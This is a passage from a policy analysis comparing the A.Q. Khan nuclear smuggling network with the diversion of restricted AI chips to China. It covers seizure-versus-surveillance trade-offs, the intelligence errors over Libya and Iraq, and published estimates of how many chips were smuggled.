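| Singapore fraud | Singapore, Malaysia | Servers worth $390 million | Three | Sellers' files, seized records | At most 14 months | No confirmed seizure of servers |
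| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia | 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Shao; company not charged | Customs data, Nvidia's count, messages | Under 3 years | No seizure reported |

The delays are weaker evidence of slow detection than they seem. For at least three of the seven years in Khan's case, American intelligence already knew about the shipments. The Commerce Department began looking at Megaspeed at least nine months before the press wrote about it. For most of the chip cases, nobody outside government knows when investigators first became suspicious, so a case that looks slow may have been discovered early and then investigated quietly for a long time.

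The larger difference is that investigators knew about Libya's centrifuge parts before they were shipped. The CIA and MI6 already had sources inside Khan's network, which let them follow the parts from the factory to a particular ship. The biggest chip cases, by contrast, involve deliveries that had already happened. The exceptions are the Gatekeeper seizures, the two interrupted shipments in Florida and the $170 million order that a seller refused.

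Epoch AI argues that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting the goods, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals. Chip smugglers who coordinate by phone leave a record of their conversations, and prosecutors who obtain it can learn afterwards much of what an informer would have told them at the time. Such records are useful evidence at trial, but they don't recover the servers.

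Late discovery also does more harm with chips than with centrifuge parts. Libya could not use its centrifuge parts without the missing rotors, but a buyer can use each diverted server as soon as it arrives. If customs officers stop one server in five, the buyer can still use the other four.

Khan's network was also easier to dismantle than chip smuggling is, because it depended on a few people around Khan and Tahir. Chip smuggling requires money and contacts but no rare technical knowledge. According to Epoch AI, in 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips in China. An informer at one distributor might know nothing about the others.

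American investigators may have more inside sources than the public record shows. Officials kept the penetration of Khan's network secret until the operation was over. The Gatekeeper charges quote discussions without explaining how agents learned of them, and no indictment would mention an informer still working among the chip smugglers.

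## Deciding when to seize a shipment and when to keep watching

An official who learns of a shipment before it arrives can stop it or let it through. Stopping it keeps those goods from the buyer, but the network will then look for the leak and may find the informer. Letting it through may lead investigators to other suppliers, warehouses and customers, but the buyer gets whatever arrives in the meantime.

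### What to weigh

The harm from a delivery depends on what the buyer already has. Libya could do nothing with centrifuge casings while it had no rotors, so waiting to seize them did little harm. A weapon design does harm as soon as it arrives, because the buyer can copy it the same day.

The official also has to guess how fast the network would recover. Suppose it delivers at a steady rate. Acting now would stop it for *r* months, while watching for another *w* months would allow more arrests and stop it for *R* months. Over a period long enough to include both recoveries, waiting reduces the total delivered only if

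R > r.

If acting now would stop deliveries for six months, and acting after three more months of watching would stop them for eight, waiting prevents two more months' worth of deliveries. The length of the watch doesn't affect this comparison, because the network delivers in every month when nobody has stopped it. This simple rule makes waiting look better than it is, because it ignores the chance that the network notices the watchers, and it treats a delivery today as no worse than one next year.

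A seizure may end an informer's access or put his life in danger. Officials can reduce the risk by making the search look like a routine customs check, but that is less believable when they open only the five containers that hold the illicit goods.

Governments can often use intelligence in a negotiation long before they can use it in a trial. A defendant can challenge how prosecutors obtained a document, but a diplomat can show it in private without having to defend how spies got it. Tenet simply told Musharraf that the CIA had stolen the drawings from Khan.

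### The argument over Khan

In a passage of his memoir that Tobey quotes, Tenet argued for patience, despite the natural instinct to act at once on any sign of nuclear smuggling. He wanted the CIA to remove a network "both root and branch" so that it could not grow back. Tobey adds that the agency tried to limit the danger of waiting by watching Khan very closely.

Khan remained dangerous even under close watch. Centrifuge components reached Libya for ten months before the seizure. According to *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006), a talk by the BBC's security correspondent about his book on Khan, members of the network began copying centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai in 2002. Investigators could not track every copy of a disc the way they could track a crate to a ship.

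Some of the delay came from political obstacles and uncertainty about how to stop Khan, more than from the need to gather information. Corera describes a vigorous debate between American and British officials, who considered blowing up plants in Malaysia and rejected the idea. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, whose help the United States needed against al-Qaeda, and other governments had to be convinced that this intelligence was sound.

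The critics mainly object to inaction in earlier years. Albright and Hinderstein argue in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the United States and its allies failed to act on many hints in the 1980s and 1990s. Western agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme. Albright and Hinderstein write that without the network, Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges.

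This complaint mostly concerns an earlier period than Tenet's defence. Corera puts the last known contact with Iran at about 1999, and says the CIA and MI6 had a reasonably good idea of the Libyan deal from about 2000. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, cites a Pakistani official who dated North Korea's orders for centrifuge components to 1997–2000. Most of the known sales to Iran and North Korea therefore came before the close watching that Tenet defended. Waiting after 2000 mainly allowed the deliveries to Libya and the spread of the designs.

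The earlier failures had other causes. During the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and successive administrations certified to Congress each year that Pakistan had no bomb, despite strong evidence that it did. Analysts also misread what they saw, and watching a network is of little use if nobody works out who the goods are for. Breivik and Toft report that in the mid-1980s Western intelligence could not understand why Khan was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed.

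A German case shows how useful watching can be. Ernst Piffl, a businessman convicted in 1998 of exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan, let slip at the end of his trial that he was cooperating with German foreign intelligence. Khan still kept ordering from Piffl's firm until 2001. The authorities learned from the correspondence that Henk Slebos, a Dutch university friend of Khan's, would arrange transport for one order. They intercepted it and found ball bearings that exactly matched the Urenco design Khan had taken 25 years earlier.

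### Did the CIA ask the Dutch to let Khan go?

The most serious criticism of the intelligence agencies that kept watching concerns events in 1975, when Khan still worked in the Netherlands. Breivik and Toft write that Dutch intelligence was monitoring him because he had made technical enquiries unrelated to his own projects. American intelligence officials then persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so that the monitoring could continue.

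Breivik and Toft took this from other people's accounts. The best-known witness is Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time and later prime minister, who said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go. Lubbers was senior enough to know, but he was speaking thirty years later, and no known published document records the request.

Corera describes a less deliberate choice. He says people suspect the Dutch agencies and the CIA were watching Khan but never thought him worth stopping, because they underestimated what a developing country could do with the technology.

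Dutch officials also had a motive to attribute the decision to the Americans, because Dutch security had been poor. They had cleared Khan partly because they wrongly believed that his wife was Dutch. He repeatedly visited the enrichment plant without clearance for it, and had 16 days of unsupervised access to secret centrifuge documents. Afterwards Urenco blamed Khan's employer, the employer blamed the security authorities, and the authorities blamed Urenco.

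Dutch actions in October 1975 don't fit either account neatly. After Khan reportedly asked suspicious questions at a Swiss trade show, the authorities insisted that his employer move him away from enrichment work. They probably wouldn't have done this if they had thought him harmless. But the move also risked alerting him, which anyone hoping to watch him would have wanted to avoid. By the end of the year he had left for Pakistan.

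The CIA allegedly wanted Khan to stay free in the 1980s also. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but the case collapsed two years later because nobody had properly served him with the summons. The government decided not to prosecute him again, and he visited the Netherlands repeatedly during the decade. Intelligence officials have said that the CIA wanted to keep watching his methods and contacts.

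The claim about 1975 is plausible but unproved. Arresting Khan that autumn would have been late, since Pakistan had begun buying centrifuge components from Urenco's Dutch suppliers in August. But it might still have kept him from leaving with centrifuge designs and a list of about a hundred suppliers.

### Who can agree to a search

On the high seas, generally only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has authority over it. A foreign warship may board without that state's permission in a few situations, such as when the ship is engaged in piracy or has no nationality. Carrying centrifuge parts does not qualify, so officials need consent to a search from someone who can lawfully give it.

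The flag state can permit a boarding at sea, or the owner can order the ship into a cooperative port, where the port state can search the cargo under its own customs law. Tobey notes that the BBC China went into Taranto this way, with German and Italian consent, so nobody had to board it at sea.

Finding weapons doesn't always give a government the right to keep them. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the So San, a freighter flying no flag, and found North Korean missiles hidden under cement. Yemen said it had bought them. The United States had no legal grounds to seize them and let the ship continue.

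The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which Bush launched five months later, gave its members practice and contacts but no new right to search. The United States has also signed boarding agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries that register large merchant fleets. Under the Liberian agreement, American officials may assume they have permission to board if Liberia does not answer their request within two hours.

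Albright and Hinderstein point out that the Proliferation Security Initiative had no direct funding, that a later administration could neglect it, and that its members still had to know which ship to stop and which boxes to open.

### The Yinhe

In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, but thiodiglycol can be turned into mustard gas, and thionyl chloride can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. China investigated and denied that the chemicals were aboard.

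American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, and Gulf states refused to let it dock. It waited in international waters for about three weeks. China, the flag state, eventually agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi and Chinese inspectors worked with American technical advisers. By early September they had searched the cargo and found neither chemical. The United States said it had acted in good faith on information from several sources, and refused to apologise.

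Several sources can all be wrong if they depend on the same shipping document or informant, so an official should find out where each source got its information before counting them as separate confirmations. Even with good intelligence, an official who acts on reports that are 80 per cent likely to be right should expect one search in five to find nothing.

The Yinhe's operator lost weeks of trade because of the search, and China was left with a lasting grievance. The search also revealed that American intelligence was following Chinese cargo, and the United States gained nothing in return. China could point to the Yinhe whenever Washington made another accusation, even a true one. China has stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative, but it also objects to the initiative on legal grounds, so the Yinhe is at most part of the reason.

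A false accusation does the most damage when the accuser will need the same government's consent again. Searching a ship quietly in a friendly port limits the embarrassment, but a public pursuit makes it hard for either side to back down.

### What happened to Khan's associates

Officials who wait in order to make arrests should consider what the arrests will achieve. Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people in eight countries who had faced export-control charges by February 2007. The table lists some of them, with later outcomes.

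| Person | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Selling nuclear technology, which he confessed | Conditional pardon and house arrest |
| Rainer Vollmerich | False end-user papers for goods sent to Pakistan | Just over seven years |
| Gotthard Lerch | Helping Libya's project | Five and a half years |
| Urs Tinner | Helping Libya's project | 50 months, already served |
| Gerhard Wisser | Equipment for Libya's plant | Suspended sentence |
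| Henk Slebos | Dual-use exports to Pakistan | Four months and a fine; he appealed |
| Abu Siddiqui | Metallurgical equipment for Pakistan | Suspended sentence and a small fine |
| Johan Meyer | Equipment for Libya's plant | Prosecutors dropped the charges after six days |

Meyer's testimony led South African authorities to others, including Wisser. Investigators closed their inquiries into Peter Griffin without a prosecution, and he won damages from a London newspaper that had reported that he had been found guilty in Malaysia.

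Corera gives two reasons why so few trials succeeded. Much of the evidence was intelligence that the agencies would not share, and prosecutors had to show that a supplier knew what a part was for, when he could say he thought he was working for the Libyan oil company. Governments also failed to help each other. Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa did not answer Germany's requests for assistance in the Lerch case.

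Early news of the BBC China seizure may have made the evidence problem worse. Albright and Hinderstein report a suspicion that the news warned members of the network and that some of them destroyed critical evidence.

The Tinner case shows what can happen when a suspect may also have been a source. German police arrested Urs Tinner in October 2004, and Switzerland later held him and his brother Marco and investigated their father, Friedrich. Swiss authorities asked the United States for information and received none. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered files from the case destroyed, including nuclear weapon plans. President Pascal Couchepin announced this in May 2008 and said the aim was to keep the plans away from terrorists and other states.

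Critics suspected that the government also wanted to protect the CIA. Urs Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had worked with the agency. In 2012 Tinner, his brother and their father accepted a shortened procedure that avoided a full trial. The court sentenced the brothers to the time they had already spent in custody and gave their father a suspended sentence.

The Swiss had good reason to destroy weapon drawings, since any copy in a court archive could leak. That reason did not apply to ordinary business records, which prosecutors in other countries might have needed.

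### Why waiting costs more with chips

A hold on a customer's orders is a middle course between seizing goods and watching them. It keeps new goods from the buyer while investigators continue their work, but the buyer also learns that somebody is suspicious. In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI notes a "long gap" between the Commerce Department's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, but gives no dates. Supermicro's compliance staff had also placed holds, which Nonproarchive says Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove.

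Some other dates are public. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports from the indictment that the company began an audit of Company-1 in late 2024 and held another in August 2025. Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days of the second audit. The Commerce Department inspected in December, and prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026.

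In the Justice Department's announcement, Jay Clayton, the US attorney in charge, praised his colleagues' "swift action." The indictment came three months after the inspection, which is quick, but 29 months after the alleged conspiracy began.

Waiting produced useful evidence, because letting the December inspection go ahead gave the suspects a chance to incriminate themselves. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to conspiracy to obstruct justice. The wait did little harm if the Commerce Department's hold had already stopped the deliveries, but it could have done serious harm if servers were still leaving.

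Suppose that a smuggler delivers *f* H100-equivalents a month and that each starts work on arrival. After a delay of *m* months,

computing power received = f × m

work already done = f × m² ÷ 2.

Take *f* as 6,000, roughly the monthly average if Company-1 diverted everything it bought over two years.

| Delay | H100-equivalents received | Work done, in H100-months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36,000 | 108,000 |
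| 12 months | 72,000 | 432,000 |

Doubling the delay before officials act doubles the number of diverted chips but quadruples the total computation those chips have done by then. The chips keep running afterward unless somebody recovers them.

Deliveries can also speed up while officials are deciding. After Washington announced restrictions due to start in May 2025, Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" In the roughly three weeks to mid-May, $510 million in servers allegedly went to China, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's average for the scheme. Investigators who know a rule is about to change should expect such a rush and decide beforehand whether to stop it.

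Fear of warning the suspects may be a weaker reason to wait than it appears. In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was "very concerned". In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and carried on. Other smugglers may be more cautious, and a seizure of their own goods would be a much clearer warning than news of other people's arrests.

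Past penalties gave companies little to fear. In 2006, Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid three departments about $455,000 in fines and settlements. The export charge in the current case carries up to 20 years in prison. Supermicro is not a defendant this time, and a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

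For AI chips, officials should usually stop the goods early and reconstruct the network afterwards from phones, bank records and cooperating defendants. They can reduce the risk of losing that evidence by seizing the phones on the same day as the servers.

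## Judging what a buyer can do with what it has bought

An analyst with an accurate list of purchases still has to judge what the goods are for and whether the buyer can make them work. In 2005 the WMD Commission examined how well American analysts had done this for Libya and Iraq.

### Libya's equipment and the 2007 date

Libya's disarmament gave the commission a rare chance to compare what analysts had written with what inspectors found. In its *Case Study*, the commission says the agencies' list of equipment and materials was largely correct. The list included yellowcake (uranium concentrate) that Libya had acquired from Niger in 1978.

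U.S. intelligence agencies were poor at forecasting when Libya could build a nuclear weapon. Their joint assessment in 1999, a National Intelligence Estimate, gave 2015 as the earliest date, and the 2001 estimate moved it to 2007. By 2004, after inspections in Libya, the agencies accepted that 2007 had been unrealistic because they had ignored the difficulties Libya's engineers faced.

Before 1999, analysts regarded Libya as "an inept bungler" because it had little advanced industry, it had few trained scientists, and sanctions hampered its purchases. The reports that changed their minds are still classified. Khan's deliveries showed that Libya could get around the sanctions, but they did not give it industry or scientists. Analysts nevertheless switched to assuming something close to the worst case.

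The commission called it a fundamental error to equate procurement with capability. A state that has bought the parts for a centrifuge plant may be unable to assemble them or keep the plant running. Many analysts had no training in how a country combines components into a working system, and their employers rewarded quick reports over years of study.

The intelligence analysts received made the error easier to make. Collectors supplied far more reports about purchases than about anything else, and the commission thought this may have led analysts to give those reports too much weight. A purchase abroad leaves invoices and witnesses, while a failed test inside Libya may leave nothing a foreign agency can see. An analyst's file therefore fills with apparent progress, even though reports about centrifuge casings, however many, don't show whether the buyer can make a rotor.

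The agencies qualified their estimates of Libya's nuclear programme. The 2001 estimate assumed foreign help, and in 2002 the CIA wrote that "significant technical challenges" could delay the programme. But the estimates gave only the date by which Libya "could" have a weapon, not the likelihood that it would. A busy official would probably have remembered the date, 2007, and forgotten the qualifications.

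Analysts made similar errors about Libya's chemical weapons, which they estimated from its production capacity and access to ingredients. They thought it had made up to about 100 tonnes of mustard agent, but it declared about 24. Libya later turned out to have hidden some filled munitions, so the real gap was somewhat smaller. Analysts also estimated that it had about 1,000 chemical bombs, but it declared more than 3,500 unfilled munitions.

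### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes of 7075-T6 aluminium. Foreign authorities seized a shipment, and analysts obtained samples. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) describes the dispute that followed.

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, supported this view, judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the most nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for Iraq's Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy.

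| Evidence | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for rotors | Fourteen other countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared its own use in 1996 |
| Dimensions | Similar to some early centrifuge designs | Identical to the tubes in the Nasser 81 |
| Precision | Tighter than rockets seemed to need | Looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for less precise tubes |

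Technical tests could not settle whether the tubes were for centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges with these tubes could enrich uranium, but badly. Iraq's prototype from before the 1991 Gulf War had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year, yet it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. An order this large weakened the case for centrifuges, although a large order usually strengthens it. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country with a covert programme had ever run so many machines.

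The CIA also hired contractors to spin the tubes at high speed. Tests in January 2003 initially suggested that the tubes were too weak. After the CIA questioned the method, the contractors issued a correction saying the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Department of Energy was not persuaded. Every agency already agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, but they disagreed about whether it intended to, and a spin test can't show intent.

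The army's experts wrongly thought the tubes' walls were too thick for a rocket because they didn't know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, which the Department of Energy had published in August 2001. Their agreement made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket Iraq had copied. The agency refused on the grounds that it had already decided what the tubes were for.

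When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the army's experts called this "a poorly disguised cover story". But Iraq would have given the same answer whether or not it was true, so the answer was not evidence either way. By treating it as further evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges, analysts made their theory impossible to disprove. They had missed much of Iraq's enrichment work before 1991 and were determined not to be fooled again.

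In October 2002 most agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's bureau dissented. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but joined the majority because of other evidence, including reports, based on forged documents, of a uranium deal with Niger. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

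After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons programmes, concluded that centrifuge work had ended in 1991. It found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme said that making rotors from the tubes would have been impractical. Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which were a better size for centrifuges, but was using them in the rocket programme.

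Some facts still didn't fit the rocket explanation well. Iraq had used less precise tubes in earlier rockets, and it accepted lower-quality Iraqi-made ones just before the war. The survey group attributed the strict specifications largely to fear and haste. The engineers had a demanding boss and no time to find out why their rockets were inaccurate, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that would help. An innocent explanation can be true even if it depends on the buyer having made poor decisions.

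### Four things to write down

The mistakes over Libya and Iraq suggest a short procedure for analysts judging what a list of purchases means.

1. List what the buyer still lacks, including materials, equipment and anything it has bought but not yet made to work.
2. Estimate its skills from evidence other than purchases, such as its industry, its trained staff and what it has built before.
3. Give the probability of success by the earliest date, and a more likely date as well.
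4. Write down the best innocent explanation, what evidence would confirm it, and who could supply that evidence.

For Libya, the first step would have exposed more than the missing rotors. Uranium made up about 68 per cent of the weight of Libya's two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, and at most 0.7 per cent of that uranium was uranium-235:

2,000 kg × 0.68 × 0.007 ≈ 9.5 kg of uranium-235.

The commission's figures for Iraq imply that a weapon needs 21 to 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Even if Libya had separated every atom of uranium-235 from the hexafluoride it had, it would have had at most enough for about half a weapon. It would have had to get a conversion plant running before it could make more hexafluoride from its yellowcake.

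The third step matters because a programme fails if any essential part fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Libya had a 70 per cent chance of solving each of four problems by 2007: making rotors, running a cascade, producing more hexafluoride and building the weapon itself. If the four were independent,

chance of a weapon by 2007 = 0.7⁴ ≈ 24 per cent.

The statement "Libya could have a weapon by 2007" would then be true, but the chance of its having one by that date would be less than one in four. The four problems were probably not independent, because the same few engineers would have worked on several of them. This dependence would raise the chance, but not above 70 per cent.

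### What diverted AI chips still need

An AI server works soon after delivery, so assuming that a buyer can use what it has bought is a smaller mistake for chips than for centrifuge parts. But a buyer with thousands of chips may still be unable to train a large model across them.

| Need | To run a model on one eight-chip server | To train one model on thousands of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Networking | An ordinary connection | Fast links between all the servers |
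| Power | About 10 kilowatts | Several megawatts |
| Cooling | A suitable server room | A system built for the site |
| Spare parts | The owner can wait for a repair | Spares on site |
| Software | Widely available programs | Tools to divide the work and recover from failures |
| Staff | A technician | Engineers who have run large clusters |

Power and buildings are rarely the obstacle in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that builders there routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under a year. At Scher and Thiergart's ratio of 6 megawatts per 5,000 H100s, one such site could hold about 83,000 of the chips.

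Failures are a bigger problem in a large cluster than in a single server. Chinese repairers say an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. If failures are spread evenly over time, then

average time between failures = average life of a chip ÷ number of chips.

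In a cluster of 10,000 chips, one would fail every 1.8 to 4.4 hours. A single failure can halt a training run that uses all the chips, so the engineers need software that regularly saves the work and restarts it on a spare. A company that only uses its chips to answer users' questions can switch off the faulty server and carry on with the others.

Analysts also need to estimate a buyer's skills separately. Libya had few people who could have run a centrifuge plant, but Chinese AI companies have trained models near the world's best. A local government or small trading firm might struggle to use the same chips. An analyst could write, again with invented numbers, that an experienced company with 10,000 diverted H100s has a 95 per cent chance of serving users with them within a month and a 60 per cent chance of training one model on all of them within six months.

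### Repaired, installed or idle

China's repair trade suggests that buyers can keep restricted Nvidia chips running without the company's support, although Nvidia, which cannot legally repair or replace the chips there, says that using them without its support is a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". By July 2025 about a dozen firms offered repairs. One in Shenzhen told Reuters that it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, typically for $1,400 to $2,800 each, and it had a test room for 256 servers. Another could handle 200 a month. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes how repairers also salvage components from dead boards, which gives owners some spare parts without Nvidia's help.

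Industry sources told Reuters that some of the H100s and A100s had run around the clock for years, which is direct evidence of heavy use. But the repair figures come from the repair firms themselves, and some of them describe how many chips the firms could repair rather than how many they did. Some of the chips may also have been imported legally, because the A100 was on sale for two years before the ban.

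Researchers have also found newer chips in operation. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s, enough for four typical servers, in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava could not tell where the machines physically were, and a connected chip may be doing little work.

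In another case, a Shanghai company offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. Bloomberg reviewed the lender's filings, which included a serial number and placed the rack in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed (The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026)). Such racks can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive once claimed they were too big to smuggle.

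The manufacturer, Gigabyte, then said the rack was a licensed sample it shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). If so, Gigabyte's own export may have been lawful, but someone still had to move the rack to Shanghai, and shipping these chips to China has always required an American licence. An analyst should ask for the Malaysian recipient's delivery papers and any record of a re-export. A photograph or visit would also help, because a loan filing records what a borrower pledged, which may not match what is in the building.

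Many Chinese computing centres are largely idle. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) gives figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology for 2025, when the country's AI centres used 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion available chip-hours, or about 37 per cent. But Alibaba's chief executive said that almost none of the company's cards were idle.

The average combines very different sites. At one centre in western China, fewer than half the racks held equipment, and the installed servers ran at under 30 per cent of capacity, according to Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026). Together these figures mean the centre used less than 15 per cent of its planned capacity. Guancha adds that 1,000 poorly connected chips can do less work than 200 well-run ones.

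None of these figures separates diverted chips from the rest, and diverted chips are probably used more than average. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports shortages of advanced computing power while weaker chips sit underused, partly because of incompatible software. Prices are consistent with this shortage. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 dealers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price. Spread over four years, $3.4 million is about $2,300 a day, which gives the owner a strong reason to keep the server running.

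An analyst who assumed that diverted chips were idle 70 per cent of the time would probably underestimate their use, but it would also be wrong to assume that every installed chip is fully used. A Shanghai computing executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* distinguishes between chips installed in a rack, chips allocated to a customer and chips steadily doing useful work. Loan papers can help establish that chips are installed, and rental contracts that they are allocated, but establishing steady use usually requires operating records or someone who works at the site.

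## Estimating how many chips were diverted unseen

Published smuggling cases include only chips that somebody noticed. CNAS, the newsletter ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have tried to estimate how many smuggled chips reached China in total. Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most detailed.

### Chips that left and chips on sale

A smuggled chip can leave traces when someone takes it out of lawful trade and again when someone in China sells it. The diversion may show up in an indictment or a stock count, and the sale may show up in an online listing or a dealer's interview with a reporter. Epoch AI made a separate estimate from each kind of evidence. Both estimates describe the same chips, so they should roughly agree, and adding them would count every chip twice.

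To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed twelve allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The smallest concerns a college student with six chips. The two largest, Supermicro at 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed at 111,000, make up 89 per cent of the H100e total.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It then allowed for chips that bypass dealers, assuming that about 82 per cent pass through them. Its range for 2024 was 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. Taking the geometric middle of each range (the square root of its two ends multiplied together) gives

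75 dealers × 1,565 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips.

The range for sales per dealer comes from press interviews, and its top is almost 60 times its bottom. A *New York Times* reporter found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips but spoke to only 11. Dealers may exaggerate their sales to attract customers or understate them to avoid attention.

### What a simulation does with the guesses

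Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation to handle several uncertain numbers at once. The analyst gives each number a range of plausible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle answer, and the 90 per cent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent. The simulation adds no evidence, so if the analyst chose a range badly, the results will be wrong however many times the computer runs it.

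| Epoch AI's estimate through 2025 | Median, H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still higher than 615,000, the midpoint of the two medians, because both sets of results include some very high values, and a very high draw raises an average more than a very low one reduces it. With equal weights, for example, draws of 300,000 and 1.5 million average 900,000.

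Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, because an extreme draw from one is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. They may not be, since a mistake about how many of the smuggled chips were B200s could make both estimates too high or both too low.

Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e. Its simulation supports slightly less confidence, since 5 per cent of the combined results fall below 290,000.

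### Three estimates that share their inputs

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had sent about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It simulated the two routes it thought most likely: shell companies buying from resellers, and real cloud companies re-exporting part of their stock. As a separate check, its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers may advertise the same servers, and a December stock count leaves out chips sold earlier in the year.

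ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled chips as part of China's total computing power. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, estimated that smuggled chips amounted to 452,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The table gives the yearly figures from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Year | Source | Chips | H100e |
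|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates are close but not independent. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of dealers from CNAS, and generally used CNAS's range for sales per dealer too. All three estimates also depend on largely the same newspaper investigations. If the reporters misjudged the size of a typical dealer, all three would be wrong in the same direction.

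Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the most independent, because most of its quantities come from prosecutors and customs data. But it depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

The groups' estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half the smuggled chips were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. As a result, its average smuggled chip is equivalent to 1.7 H100s, compared with 1.4 in ChinaTalk's estimate.

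### From allegations to a total

The arithmetic behind the diversion estimate is simple:

total = alleged chips × accuracy ÷ detection rate.

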